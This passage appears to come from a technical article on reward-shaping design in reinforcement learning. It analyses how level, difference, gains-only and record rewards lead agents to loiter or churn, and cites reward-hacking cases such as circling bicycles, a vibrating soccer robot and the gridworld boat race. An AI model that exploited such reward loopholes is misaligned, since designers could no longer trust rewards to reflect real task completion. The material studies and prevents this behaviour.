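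The warnings may have contributed little to the improvement. When the language model received the results and a general list of common mistakes but no specific warnings, success was 88%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. On another task, removing the flooding warning raised success from 71% to 100%, although this comparison used only three runs per setting. An agent can also earn a high reward with little success when it is making progress but hasn't yet learned the last part of the task.

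Giving a bonus only once per episode stops it from accumulating. The bonus can still change the best policy, for instance by making a long detour worthwhile.

### When staying is the goal

Loitering in a high-scoring state is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to leave. Waiting is the right behavior when the task is to keep a room clean, hold a temperature steady or keep a patient healthy. The designer of such a task wants the agent to spend more time in good states, and a reward for being in those states encourages that directly.

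Episodes of the hunger task in Booth and colleagues' study had a fixed length, so the agent couldn't earn more by delaying the end. Hopper's episodes can end early, but only when the robot gets into a bad position, so it's useful to give the agent a reason to keep them going.

One way to tell loitering from maintenance is to ask what would happen if the agent left. Staying in a clean room may be useful work if the room would soon get dirty again without the agent, but it achieves nothing if the room would stay clean anyway.

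Choosing scores for a level reward used as a goal takes more care than choosing a potential, because the size of each score affects which policy is best. Suppose a heating system's score is 2 at 21°C, 1 at 18°C and 0 at 15°C. Alternating every hour between 21°C and 15°C has the same average score as staying at 18°C. A designer who dislikes the swings could lower the score for 15°C, so that alternating has a lower average than staying at 18°C.

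With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first ten steps account for about 65% of the value of staying in a good state forever, so an agent caring for a patient might accept lasting harm in exchange for a short improvement. A γ closer to 1 gives later health more weight, but it also increases the final reward needed in tasks the agent is supposed to finish.

### Repairs for loitering

Step penalties work when success is the only way to end the episode. A natural choice is to subtract the highest score from every state's score, so the best state has a reward of 0 and all others have negative rewards. In the room this means c = 2, and Finish is the best policy even with the second exit.

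But the margin is small. If cleaning took two steps instead of one, Finish would earn −2 + 0.81 = −1.19, and the agent would do better to quit. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) also cautions that large penalties can favor ending an episode as quickly as possible over completing the task. Similarly, Knox and Stone rejected purely negative feedback because it requires assuming that every ending is a success.

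A larger final reward avoids penalizing the agent for slow work, and the designer can give it only for successful endings. The finishing condition determines how large it must be. However, the final reward can't guide the agent until it has reached the goal at least once, so before then the agent learns only from the rewards for staying in high-scoring states.

The third repair is to keep giving the score as reward after the episode ends. If the room stays clean once the agent has left, the designer can set Φ(Done) to 2 and count that reward forever. Leaving is then worth 1 + 20 = 21, so Finish returns 2 + 0.9 × 21 = 20.9, compared with 20 for Loiter. Both policies get the same reward for cleanliness, so the task reward determines which is better. Unlike a potential, the score still makes cleanliness a goal, because an agent that never cleans the room gets no reward from it.

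This works only if the reward for exiting reflects the state the agent leaves behind. Using the second exit, Quit, to leave a dirty room should earn 0. If the program used a single Done state with a score of 2 for both exits, Quit would return 20, almost as much as Finish. Jena and colleagues identified this weakness in learned rewards. The designer can avoid it by giving each ending its own score, or by using fixed-length episodes in which the agent keeps receiving the score of the state it left behind.

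Making the task continuing, as Knox and Stone did, is a partial form of the same fix. If leaving the room takes the agent straight to another dirty one, repeating Finish earns rewards of 2 and 1 in turn, for a return of 2.9/(1 − 0.81) = 15.3, while Loiter still earns 20. With each new room, the agent spends one step in a state that scores 0 instead of 2, so the reward for leaving has to exceed 2. This threshold is far below the original 20 and no longer changes when a constant is added to all the scores, but a task reward of 1 is still too small.

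## Rewarding every change in the score, up or down

Under the raw difference reward, Φ(s') − Φ(s), cleaning the room earns 2, spilling or leaving costs 2, and waiting earns nothing.

The formula is the shaping term without γ, and robotics researchers use both versions. *Grana* (2026) trains robots on a discounted sum of plain changes in predicted progress, while *Event2Reward* (2026) keeps γ in the difference and gives terminal states a potential of zero. Even when γ is close to 1, the raw difference reward makes the score part of the goal, and what the agent then pursues depends on whether the learner discounts its rewards.

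### Without discounting, only the final score counts

Over n steps with no discounting, the rewards telescope:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The agent therefore does best by ending in the highest-scoring state it can reach.

With γ = 1, the raw difference reward and the shaping term have the same formula and differ only on the last step, where shaping must use a potential of 0 and the raw difference reward uses the actual score. In the parcel example, a bug that kept the final potential led the program to divide the parcels equally. A designer who uses the raw difference reward chooses this effect deliberately.

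Three paths with the same start and end show what the sum leaves out:

| Scores along the path | Raw difference return | Level return |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0, 8, 0, 8, 0, 8 | 8 | 24 |

If the score measures how complete a document is and nobody reads the document before the deadline, the three paths are equally good. If it measures a patient's comfort each hour, the patient on the first path is comfortable for five hours and the patient on the second for only one, and the designer should care about the difference. On the third path, the agent loses everything twice and recovers it twice. It gains nothing from doing this, but it isn't penalized for the time its work was undone.

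Ignoring the path has an advantage when the agent has a task to finish. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, the progress reward can total at most 5 for the ladder and 10 for fitting the new bulb, however long the episode lasts. The designers point out that a fitted bulb stays fitted, so rewarding that state at every step would encourage the robot to remain in it until time ran out.

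*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice for agents that answer questions by inspecting images and using tools. The score is roughly the share of a task's subgoals that a checking program has verified. Suppose a task has ten equal subgoals and 20 steps. Under the level reward, an agent that completes one subgoal on the first step and nothing else earns 0.1 × 20 = 2, while an agent that completes all ten on the last step earns only 1. Under the raw difference reward, the first agent earns 0.1 and the second earns 1. In the paper's own comparison, the share of tasks fully completed was 3.2 percentage points higher with the difference reward than with the level reward.

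An agent rewarded this way can still have a reason to work quickly. Chen and colleagues note that the number of actions is limited, so reaching one subgoal early leaves more actions for the others. They also subtract a penalty for each error, equal to the reward for an average subgoal. Without this penalty, an agent that lost a piece of evidence and found it again would get the same total as one that never lost it.

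*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) uses the undiscounted difference to train language-model agents on long computing tasks. A program compares the agent's files with known correct intermediate results and scores them from 0 to 1. The agent earns 1 for submitting a correct solution, plus a progress reward of 0.25 times the sum of all changes in the score. The files score 0 at the start, so the progress reward equals 0.25 times the final score, and two attempts that produce the same files by different routes earn the same amount of it.

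That seems reasonable when people will use only the files. It would be less reasonable if the steps taken had downsides that the score doesn't measure, such as spending money on computing or damaging another system.

Hu and colleagues say they deliberately change the objective by keeping the final score. A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so no single failure can beat a success. But they acknowledge that averages over many attempts can favor the wrong policy. Suppose one policy succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise leaves files that score 0, while another never succeeds but always scores 0.9. The first earns 0.125 on average and the second earns 0.225, although the task reward alone would favor the first.

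The cancellation also requires gains and losses to be on the same scale. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge a robot's progress from images. The model expresses a gain as a share of the distance still to go and a loss as a share of the distance already covered. Going from 50% to 75% complete is a gain of one half, and going back is a loss of one third. If the robot received these numbers as rewards, each round trip would give it a net reward of one sixth. *Robo-Dopamine* avoids this by converting them back into changes in total progress, which are 0.25 and −0.25 in this example.

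### With discounting, time in good states counts again

With a discount factor below 1, a later loss no longer cancels an earlier gain of the same size. To see what remains, split the reward into two parts:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The first part is the shaping term, which adds up to −Φ(s₀) over an infinite horizon. The second is the level reward multiplied by 1 − γ. The return from the raw difference reward is therefore

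−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁),

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Collecting the terms for each state gives the same result. The agent gains Φ(s₁) on the first step and loses it on the second, but discounting reduces the loss to γΦ(s₁), so the agent keeps (1 − γ)Φ(s₁). It keeps the same fraction of every later score, multiplied by the usual discount.

Since −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, the raw difference reward on its own ranks policies in the same order as the level reward. If the three paths above stay at 8 after their last step, their returns at γ = 0.9 are 8, 5.25 and 6.70, so the path that reached 8 first and stayed there is now the best.

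In the room, the score's contribution is one tenth of what it was under the level reward:

| Policy | Raw difference reward | Task reward | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Loiter | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Churn | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

Loitering still ranks first. Finish was far behind Churn under the level reward but is now just ahead of it, because the task reward is unchanged while the score has less influence.

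An agent in Clean can wait, which earns nothing, or leave for a final payment P and lose the difference in score. Leaving pays only if

P > Φ(Clean) − Φ(Done),

which is 2 in the room. Under the level reward, the threshold was 20 and rose as γ approached 1. With the raw difference reward, it is 2 at any discount factor. It is also 2 without discounting, provided the episode has a time limit. Loiter then ends with a total of 2, while Finish gains 2 for cleaning, loses 2 on leaving and collects the task reward of 1.

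The threshold doesn't depend on where the designer sets the zero point, as long as Done's score shifts by the same amount as the others. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the differences unchanged. But if the program always gives a terminal state a score of 0, adding 5 to Dirty and Clean alone raises the threshold from 2 to 7.

### The effect of omitting γ

Compared with the shaping term, the raw difference reward gives the agent an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s') at each step. In the room, this extra reward is 0.2 whenever a move ends in Clean, which cancels the 0.2 that shaping subtracts for each step of waiting there. The agent therefore benefits from postponing the loss of 2 forever.

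Raising γ doesn't solve the problem. At γ = 0.999, the extra reward in Clean is only 0.002 per step, but its discounted sum over an endless run is still 2. Shorter time steps don't help either. Tan and colleagues show that as the steps get shorter, the shaping reward per unit of time approaches the score's rate of change minus λΦ, where λ is the discount rate. The raw difference reward omits λΦ, which doesn't depend on the length of a step.

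*Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that changes in its objective don't cancel exactly under discounting. It suggests either a single reward at the end or a shaping term with the correct discount, but only the single reward makes the final result the goal.

Leaving out γ is one case of a more general mismatch. Suppose the reward uses a discount g, so that each step earns gΦ(s') − Φ(s), while the learner discounts its rewards by γ. The same algebra gives a return of

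−Φ(s₀) + (g − γ) Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁).

The raw difference reward has g = 1. If g equals γ, the sum disappears and only the shaping result remains. If g is smaller than γ, the agent loses reward for time in high-scoring states. Suppose a designer computes the room's shaping terms with g = 0.9 but trains the agent with γ = 0.99. Loiter's return falls to −18, while Finish earns 0.81. The error happens to help here, but it would hurt if the agent were supposed to keep the room clean.

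In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately use different discount factors to compute rewards and to add them up. They use a pretrained model to estimate how much of a task a language-model agent has completed, and reward each change in that estimate, computed with a discount factor of γ. They then sum the rewards with a smaller discount factor, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. As a result, an agent earns more for making progress early and keeping it than for losing progress and regaining it, even if both attempts end the same way. Setting γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9 gives exactly the raw difference reward with a learner's discount factor of 0.9.

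The smaller discount factor also applies to the reward for success. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a success 30 steps after the first reward counts for about 4% of its full value (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). A designer who lowers ρ to make steady progress matter more therefore also makes distant success matter less. Adding a small level reward to a correct shaping term would let the designer adjust the two separately.

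### A proof that the reward encourages stagnation

Tan and colleagues use the discounted formula to argue against the raw difference reward in robotics. Their score runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. They begin with an episode of n steps and derive the return

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻²Φ(sₙ₋₁)] + γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ).

As n grows without limit, the last term shrinks to zero because the score never exceeds 1, leaving only the infinite sum. Maximizing the return is therefore the same as maximizing discounted progress over time. The researchers conclude that a robot would reach a high-progress state quickly and stay there instead of completing the task, a problem they call a semantic trap.

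The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on what happens to the score at the end. The last term vanishes if the robot never finishes, because the episode is infinite, but a robot that finishes after finitely many steps keeps γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ). It would earn the same amount by remaining in the final state forever, because an endless series of rewards of (1 − γ)Φ(sₙ) is worth Φ(sₙ) when it begins.

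Suppose a robot has a progress score of 0.9 and can complete the task on its next move. Waiting forever earns 0. Finishing raises the score to 1 and earns 0.1, even without a task reward. If we dropped the last term for the finishing robot too, we would wrongly calculate its return as −0.9 and conclude that waiting is better.

The room gives the same result if Done keeps the score of the clean room the agent leaves behind. With Φ(Done) = 2, leaving doesn't change the score. Finish returns 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, compared with 2 for Loiter, so the agent no longer has an incentive to wait. Without the task reward, the two policies would tie at 2, and any positive reward for leaving would break the tie.

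The level reward achieved this only if the agent kept receiving the final score after the episode ended. The raw difference reward does so automatically, because it never subtracts the final score. As before, each ending needs its own score.

A robot may still stagnate when the last part of a task is risky. Tan and colleagues describe a robot that prefers a safe but unfinished state to a risky attempt at completion, and this choice can have the higher expected reward. Suppose that, from a score of 0.9, an attempt either completes the task or permanently reduces the score to 0.4. With no task reward, success gains 0.1 and failure loses 0.5, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than five times in six. Adding a task reward of 1 lowers the required chance to about 31%. With the task reward alone, an attempt with any chance of success is better than waiting forever.

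Errors in the score can have a similar effect. The same researchers warn that their progress model may give falsely high scores in unfamiliar situations. If it scores a badly aligned part at 0.97 and the finished assembly at 0.95, the robot loses 0.02 by finishing. Their robots did stall in nearly finished states when trained without policy-invariant shaping, and their success rate fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. The proof alone doesn't explain that result, because completion has the highest score in their system, so the robot should try to reach it.

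### Hunger, thirst and the reduction of drives

A theory of animal motivation uses the same reward and reaches the opposite verdict. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that animals must keep quantities such as body temperature and blood glucose near certain setpoints. They define a drive, D, that grows with the distance between the body's internal state and its setpoints. An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces the drive:

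reward = D(before) − D(after).

This is a raw difference reward with Φ = −D. Eating is rewarding when the animal is hungry and punishing once it has had enough. The theory builds on the psychologist Clark Hull's idea of drive reduction, which dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, a later extension, combines the theory with neural networks to study eating over longer periods.

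Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for any path ending at the setpoint,

discounted rewards = D(start) − (1 − γ) × discounted drives.

An animal that maximizes its discounted reward therefore also minimizes its discounted deviation from the setpoint. This is the same equation as Tan and colleagues' with the sign of the score reversed, and the last term is absent because the drive is zero at the setpoint. The incentive to stay in a good state looked like a trap for a robot, but an animal needs it because its body benefits from staying there and has no task to finish.

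The theory predicts that an animal will prefer to experience a helpful outcome before a harmful one. Suppose its drive is 4, and it will experience one outcome that lowers the drive by 3 and another that raises it by 3. With γ = 0.9, taking the helpful outcome first earns 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, while the reverse order earns −3 + 2.7 = −0.3. Without discounting, both orders earn 0, even though the drive falls to 1 midway through the first order and rises to 7 midway through the second.

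Keramati and Gutkin infer that animals must discount future rewards to remain stable. They illustrate this with an hour's walk between two points on a hill, where the walker wants to keep the total height along the route low. The best plan is to go down at once, stay at the bottom and climb back at the end. They suggest that without discounting, only the two endpoints would matter. That is true of the total change in height, but a walker who wanted to keep the sum of heights low would go straight down even without discounting.

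Discounting is therefore necessary only because the theory rewards changes. An animal that received a reward of −D at every moment would have a reason to stay near its setpoint even without discounting. The effect of discounting is weak when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, one extra unit of drive for one step lowers the total discounted reward by only 0.01, so a modest reward of another kind could outweigh it.

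The researchers' simulations also complicate the claim. Their agents, which learned by moving an internal state up or down one unit at a time, stayed within certain bounds even with no discounting. A likely reason is that immediate punishment discouraged them from repeating steps away from the setpoint. The formula for the return describes the best policy, whereas these agents were still learning from individual rewards.

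The same work shows how a reward that never cancels can disturb the balance. To model very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus T to the drive reduction from each portion, and no later step subtracts it. If the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint and each portion raises the internal state by K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). With T = 4 and K = 1, the animal behaves as if its setpoint were 2 units higher. In the simulations, agents with access to such food ate more and settled above their true setpoint.

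## Rewarding improvements only

The gains-only reward gives the agent every increase in the score and charges nothing for decreases:

max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)).

Designers may choose to reward only improvements because this doesn't punish a learner for setbacks, and because gains can be easier to measure than states. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) point out that weighing the dirt an agent has cleaned up is easier than determining how clean the floor is. But they warn that a clever agent would respond by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleaning it up.

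In the room, the agent earns 2 each time it cleans, plus the task reward of 1 for leaving:

| Policy | Gains-only reward | Task reward | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Loiter | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Churn | 10.53 | 0 | 10.53 |

Churn cleans on every second step, so it earns 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.53. It earned the same under the level reward, but Loiter earned 20 there. Because staying in Clean now earns nothing, the best policy is to keep leaving Clean and returning to it.

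A large enough reward for leaving would still make Finish the best policy. At γ = 0.9, an agent in Clean that spills and cleans forever gets a return of 0.9 × 10.53 = 9.47, so the reward for leaving has to exceed that. At γ = 0.99, it has to exceed about 99.5. Adding a constant to the scores of Dirty and Clean could help with the level reward, but it does nothing here because cleaning still raises the score by 2.

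Under a time limit, the agent can repeatedly spill and clean and still finish the task. With ten steps and no discounting, it can clean five times, spill four times and leave on the last step, for a total reward of 11 instead of 3. A designer who checked only whether the agent completed the task would miss the repeated spilling.

### How much to charge for losses

Suppose the designer pays a for each point gained and charges b for each point lost. An agent in Clean can hold the high score, which earns nothing, or spill and clean again. Spilling costs 2b. Cleaning earns 2a one step later, which is worth 2γa now. Churning therefore beats holding exactly when

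b < γa.

The size of the change in score cancels out. With a reward of a = 1 per point gained and γ = 0.9, the charge b must be at least 0.9 per point lost to remove the incentive to churn. If the gain comes k steps after the loss, churning is better than holding only when b < γᵏa, so a smaller charge is enough to deter slower loops. Charging the full amount, b = a, makes churning worse than holding at any discount factor below 1.

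The charge also affects leaving. If Done has a score of 0, the agent loses 2b when it leaves Clean, so it prefers leaving to waiting only when b is below 0.5. But it prefers leaving to churning only when b is above about 0.99, so no single charge makes Finish the best policy. If Done keeps the clean room's score of 2, the agent loses nothing by leaving, and any charge above 0.805 makes Finish the best policy.

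We can see what a partial charge leaves behind by splitting the reward in two. Write x for the change in score and |x| for its size without the sign. The reward for a step is then

((a + b)/2) × x + ((a − b)/2) × |x|.

Without discounting, the first part telescopes, so its total depends only on the first and last scores. The second part rewards movement in either direction. For the gains-only reward, with a = 1 and b = 0, the agent earns half the net change plus half the total movement. If the score goes 0, 8, 0, 8, 0, 8, the net change is 8 and the total movement is 40, so the agent earns 4 + 20 = 24. If the score rises from 0 to 8 and stays there, the agent earns 8.

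The second part also rewards measurement noise. Suppose a sensor reads the cleanliness score 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability at each step. The reading then rises by 0.2 in a quarter of steps, even if the room stays the same. An agent that does nothing receives an average of 0.05 per step, for a discounted total of 5 at γ = 0.99, which is more than the reward for cleaning the room.

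### A test for profitable loops

In a larger problem, profitable loops may be hard to spot. A general test is whether the rewards add up to zero around every loop. When there is no discounting and the agent can get from any state to any other, a reward that passes this test must be a difference in some score.

We can find that score by giving a starting state a score of 0 and every other state the total reward along any route to it from the start. The choice of route doesn't matter, because if two routes to a state had different totals, adding the same way back to both would make two loops with different totals, but every loop must total zero. The reward for any move is then the score of the state it reaches minus the score of the state it leaves.

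The gains-only reward fails this test on every loop that changes the score. The gains around a loop equal the losses, but the reward counts only the gains.

With discounting, the test needs a different form, because the total reward around a loop can be nonzero even for a shaping term. Jenner and colleagues treat states as points on a graph and possible moves as arrows between them. The raw difference in scores is then the usual gradient of a function on a graph, and the shaping term is the same gradient with a discount factor. In vector calculus, a nonzero curl shows that a force field isn't a gradient. The researchers' version of the curl is the difference between the discounted returns of two two-step routes with the same start and end. For a shaping term, this difference is always zero.

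In the room, an agent in Clean can wait twice or spill and then clean. Both routes end in Clean, and the added rewards are:

| Reward | Wait twice | Spill, then clean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Raw difference | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gains-only | 0 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Shaping term | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |

A positive difference favors waiting, and a negative one favors making a mess. Only the shaping term is neutral.

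A single nonzero difference proves that a reward is not a shaping term. To prove that it is one, we need a difference of zero for every such pair of routes, and the agent must be able to reach a common state one step after any two moves from the same state. The room meets the latter condition if it has the second exit from Dirty, because the agent can then reach Done from every state in one step.

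### Bicycles, balls and boats

The best-known example of churning comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

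If the goal is far away and the reward is proportional to the distance gained, riding one lap of a circle with a radius of 20 meters earns the reward for about 40 meters of progress. The lap ends where it began, so the bicycle can earn the same reward again.

Toryn Klassen's slides on the shaping paper by Ng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move forward from one of the four positions to the next. A step forward and a step back therefore give a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the agent can collect more than 100 by going back and forth, so it has no reason to stop. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip gives a total of −2.

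Parr uses a different bicycle example, in which the designer adds a reward for balancing. The agent may then ride in circles because turning towards the goal is risky and staying upright keeps earning reward. That would be loitering, so penalizing the agent for riding away from the goal would be the wrong fix. Either kind of reward can make an agent ride in circles, so a designer has to check what the agent earns on each step.

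In another of Parr's examples, a soccer robot receives a reward for getting the ball and for scoring goals. The robot "vibrates", touching the ball over and over, and never tries to score. We can describe this with a score of 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 when it isn't. Under a gains-only reward, each new touch earns 1 and losing contact has no penalty. A level reward would encourage the robot to stay in contact with the ball.

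The boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, has a similar loophole. The agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a square track of eight tiles, four of which have arrows. It gets 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 on every step. An agent that sails properly alternates between arrow tiles and corners, so its rewards are 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. An agent that keeps entering the same arrow tile in the arrow's direction and backing out gets the same sequence. The two policies therefore have the same return at any discount factor, and the agent cannot tell from its rewards which one the designer wants.

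The environment also calculates a score that the agent doesn't see. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) explains that this score rewards each clockwise move and penalizes each counterclockwise one. Stepping back and forth therefore leaves it at zero.

A full lap returns the boat to its starting tile with a positive hidden score, so this score also fails the loop test. The failure is harmless here because going round the track is the task. The test can find loops that earn reward, but the designer has to decide whether the agent should follow them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the boat race among its tests of agents built on language models.

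*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives a household example much like Russell and Norvig's. An agent that receives a reward each time it sweeps up trash might dump the trash out and sweep it up again. The paper mentions learning the reward from human feedback as one alternative. But human feedback can also reward an agent for repeating a cycle like this.

### Praise for good steps

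In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied how people teach a simulated dog to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. The map had nine tiles, and the correct route took four moves. In the first experiment, participants watched 24 different dogs make one move each and responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, no response and praise to a few treats (1).

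The researchers also asked participants which combinations of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to no feedback at all. The answers let the researchers look for profitable loops without assuming, for example, that one treat makes up for one shock. By their own judgments, 36 of 39 participants had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. When the researchers instead used the numbers on the scale to calculate the best policy for γ = 0.99, they found loops for 38 of 39.

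One loop led three steps along the path and then back to the start through the garden. It earned 1.20 on average. Participants usually punished dogs for entering the garden, but not enough to cancel the rewards for the other moves.

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, the average response over all 24 moves was −0.03, almost exactly balanced. The loops therefore don't seem to come from the tendency Knox and Stone found in human trainers to give more reward than punishment. A dog can repeat the moves that earn rewards and avoid most of the others, so feedback that averages about zero over the whole map can still be positive around a loop.

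Participants mostly followed one of two patterns. Fifteen judged whether each move was correct. Sixteen others judged the tile the dog stepped onto, and rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Under the second pattern, a dog could earn rewards by walking up and down the path.

A good teacher might give generous rewards at first and withdraw them once the dog has learned. To test this, the researchers asked participants to train a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it received. Participants did reduce their rewards, but after two days of perfect behavior, the loop through the garden still yielded a total reward of 0.67 on average. In a longer version with seven perfect days, it yielded 0.19, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Participants were still clearly rewarding individual steps along the path,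 so other loops may still have yielded a positive total.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments mainly to communicate which actions are correct. A learner that interprets praise as information can work out the route and go into the house, whereas one that maximizes praise has a reason to stay outside. The researchers modeled the first kind of learner as one that considers every policy the teacher might have in mind and infers from the feedback which is most likely.

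For a learner that maximizes reward, they suggest rewarding only the final step into the house or punishing backward steps enough to offset the rewards for going forward. A time limit isn't enough, because a dog with six steps available can spend two going back and forth on the path and still reach the house, as the agent in the room could with ten.

### Damage the agent did not cause

Churning doesn't require the agent to make the mess itself. Suppose the room has an open window that lets in dirt, so a clean room becomes dirty on the next step. The agent can prevent this by spending that step closing the window, after which the room stays clean. It can also leave the window open and clean every time the room gets dirty. Ignoring the reward for leaving, the returns from a clean room with the window open are:

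| Reward | Close the window | Keep cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gains-only | 0 | 9.47 |
| Raw difference | 0 | −1.05 |
| Raw difference, but no charge for dirt from the window | 0 | 9.47 |
| Level | 20 | 9.47 |

Under the gains-only reward, the agent gets nothing for preventing dirt and gets more reward if it lets dirt gather before cleaning. This may be harder for a designer to notice than spilling, because the agent never makes a mess and looks hardworking.

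The third row shows that penalizing the agent only for damage it caused restores the whole incentive to leave the window open, though that rule might seem fairer. The penalty has to cover every loss the agent could have prevented, including by closing a window. If the designer can't tell which losses those are, penalizing all losses is safer.

The full penalty for losses works here because the learner discounts its rewards. Without discounting, the losses and gains cancel, so the agent has no reason to close the window unless the episode might end while the room is dirty. Rewarding the level of cleanliness makes closing the window better even without discounting, because the agent is then in a clean room twice as often. This supports Russell and Norvig's advice to measure how clean the floor is when the designer wants it to stay clean.

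### Paying only for new records

The record reward stops repeat payments without charging for losses. If M is the highest score so far in the episode, the agent receives

max(0, Φ(s') − M).

Cleaning the room for the first time earns 2, and cleaning it again earns nothing. Finish therefore returns 2.9, while Loiter and Churn both return 2. Finish is now the best policy whether Done has a score of 0 or 2.

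If M and M' are the highest scores reached before and after a move, the record reward is M' − M. This is a raw difference reward with the record in place of the current score. The record never falls, so the reward is never negative. Without discounting, the total reward is the highest score reached minus the starting score, however many times the score falls and recovers.

With discounting, the agent earns the same as if it received (1 − γ)M' at every step, apart from a constant set by the starting score. It therefore gets credit for its best state forever, even after that state is gone. This makes a record reward a poor choice for maintenance tasks. In the open-window example, an agent that has already cleaned the room once earns 0 whether or not it closes the window.

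Rewarding only improvements can also favor a brief success over a lasting one. Suppose an agent's current score is 5, which is also its record. It can move to 8 and then collapse to 0, or move to 7 and stay there. The first option earns 3 and the second earns 2. After the collapse, the agent earns nothing for recovering until its score exceeds 8.

The record reward also lacks policy invariance. For example, the agent might be able to polish the clean room, which takes one step and raises the score from 2 to 3. Under the task reward alone, leaving at once is worth 1 and polishing first is worth 0.9. The record reward adds 1 for polishing, so polishing first is now worth 1.9 and becomes the better choice. This is fine if the designer wants the room polished, but if the score was only meant to guide the agent towards the exit, the reward encourages an unnecessary step.

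A designer who wants only to guide learning can use the record M as the potential. The reward is then γM' − M, with the potential set to zero when the episode ends. The shaping theorem applies as long as the state includes M. Leaving at once is now worth −1 and polishing first is worth −1.1, the same difference as under the task reward.

*APEX* (Wang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler record rule to train a humanoid robot to climb onto platforms up to 0.8 meters high, about 114% of its leg length. Its "ratchet" reward is 0 when the robot beats its best progress so far and −1 when it doesn't. For climbing up, the rule applied separately to the height of the robot's lower body and the forward position of its center of mass, until the robot reached the goal. The value estimator also received the best progress so far as an input.

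The researchers compared the ratchet reward with a gains-only rule that rewarded the robot whenever either measure rose from one step to the next. Under the gains-only rule, the robot learned to move back and forth at the edge of the platform, advancing slowly and retreating abruptly. It received the same reward for a small improvement as for a large one, so advancing slowly brought more rewards, and retreating quickly wasted little time. Rewarding movement toward the goal led to the same behavior. With the ratchet reward, the trained robot climbed up in 98.8% of 1,000 simulated trials.

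Wang and colleagues see an advantage in ignoring the size of each improvement, because the robot has no reason to rush and can wait until its hands and feet are secure. In a recorded climb, its torso paused near the edge while it placed its leading leg on the platform. But in principle, a robot could also avoid the penalty by moving forward slightly on every step without ever arriving. The ratchet reward is never positive, so it could also encourage the robot to end the episode early. The researchers added a constant reward for survival to discourage this.

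In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) have the agent maximize the highest single reward in an episode instead of the sum of rewards. If each reward is the score of the state reached, the agent has the same objective as under an undiscounted record reward. The learner again needs to keep track of the maximum so far. With that extra variable, the researchers derive a counterpart of the Bellman equation and prove that it has a unique solution.

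The first test used a chain of states with a moderate reward halfway and a high reward at the goal. The method found the best policy faster than the standard method. In simulated mazes, it learned from several imperfect rewards, while standard algorithms needed a more carefully tuned reward. It also learned to push and slide objects in two simulated robotics tasks where the standard version of the same algorithm learned nothing.

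The method works only if reaching the goal earns a higher reward than any state along the way. In the room, arriving in Clean earns a level reward of 2 and leaving earns 1. The highest reward is 2 under each of Finish, Loiter and Churn, so the agent has no reason to leave. Raising the reward for leaving to 3 would make Finish the best of the three.

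## Experiments with robots

In the room example, we could calculate the best policy under each kind of reward. That is rarely possible for a robot, so researchers train robots with different rewards and compare what they learn.

### A simulated humanoid

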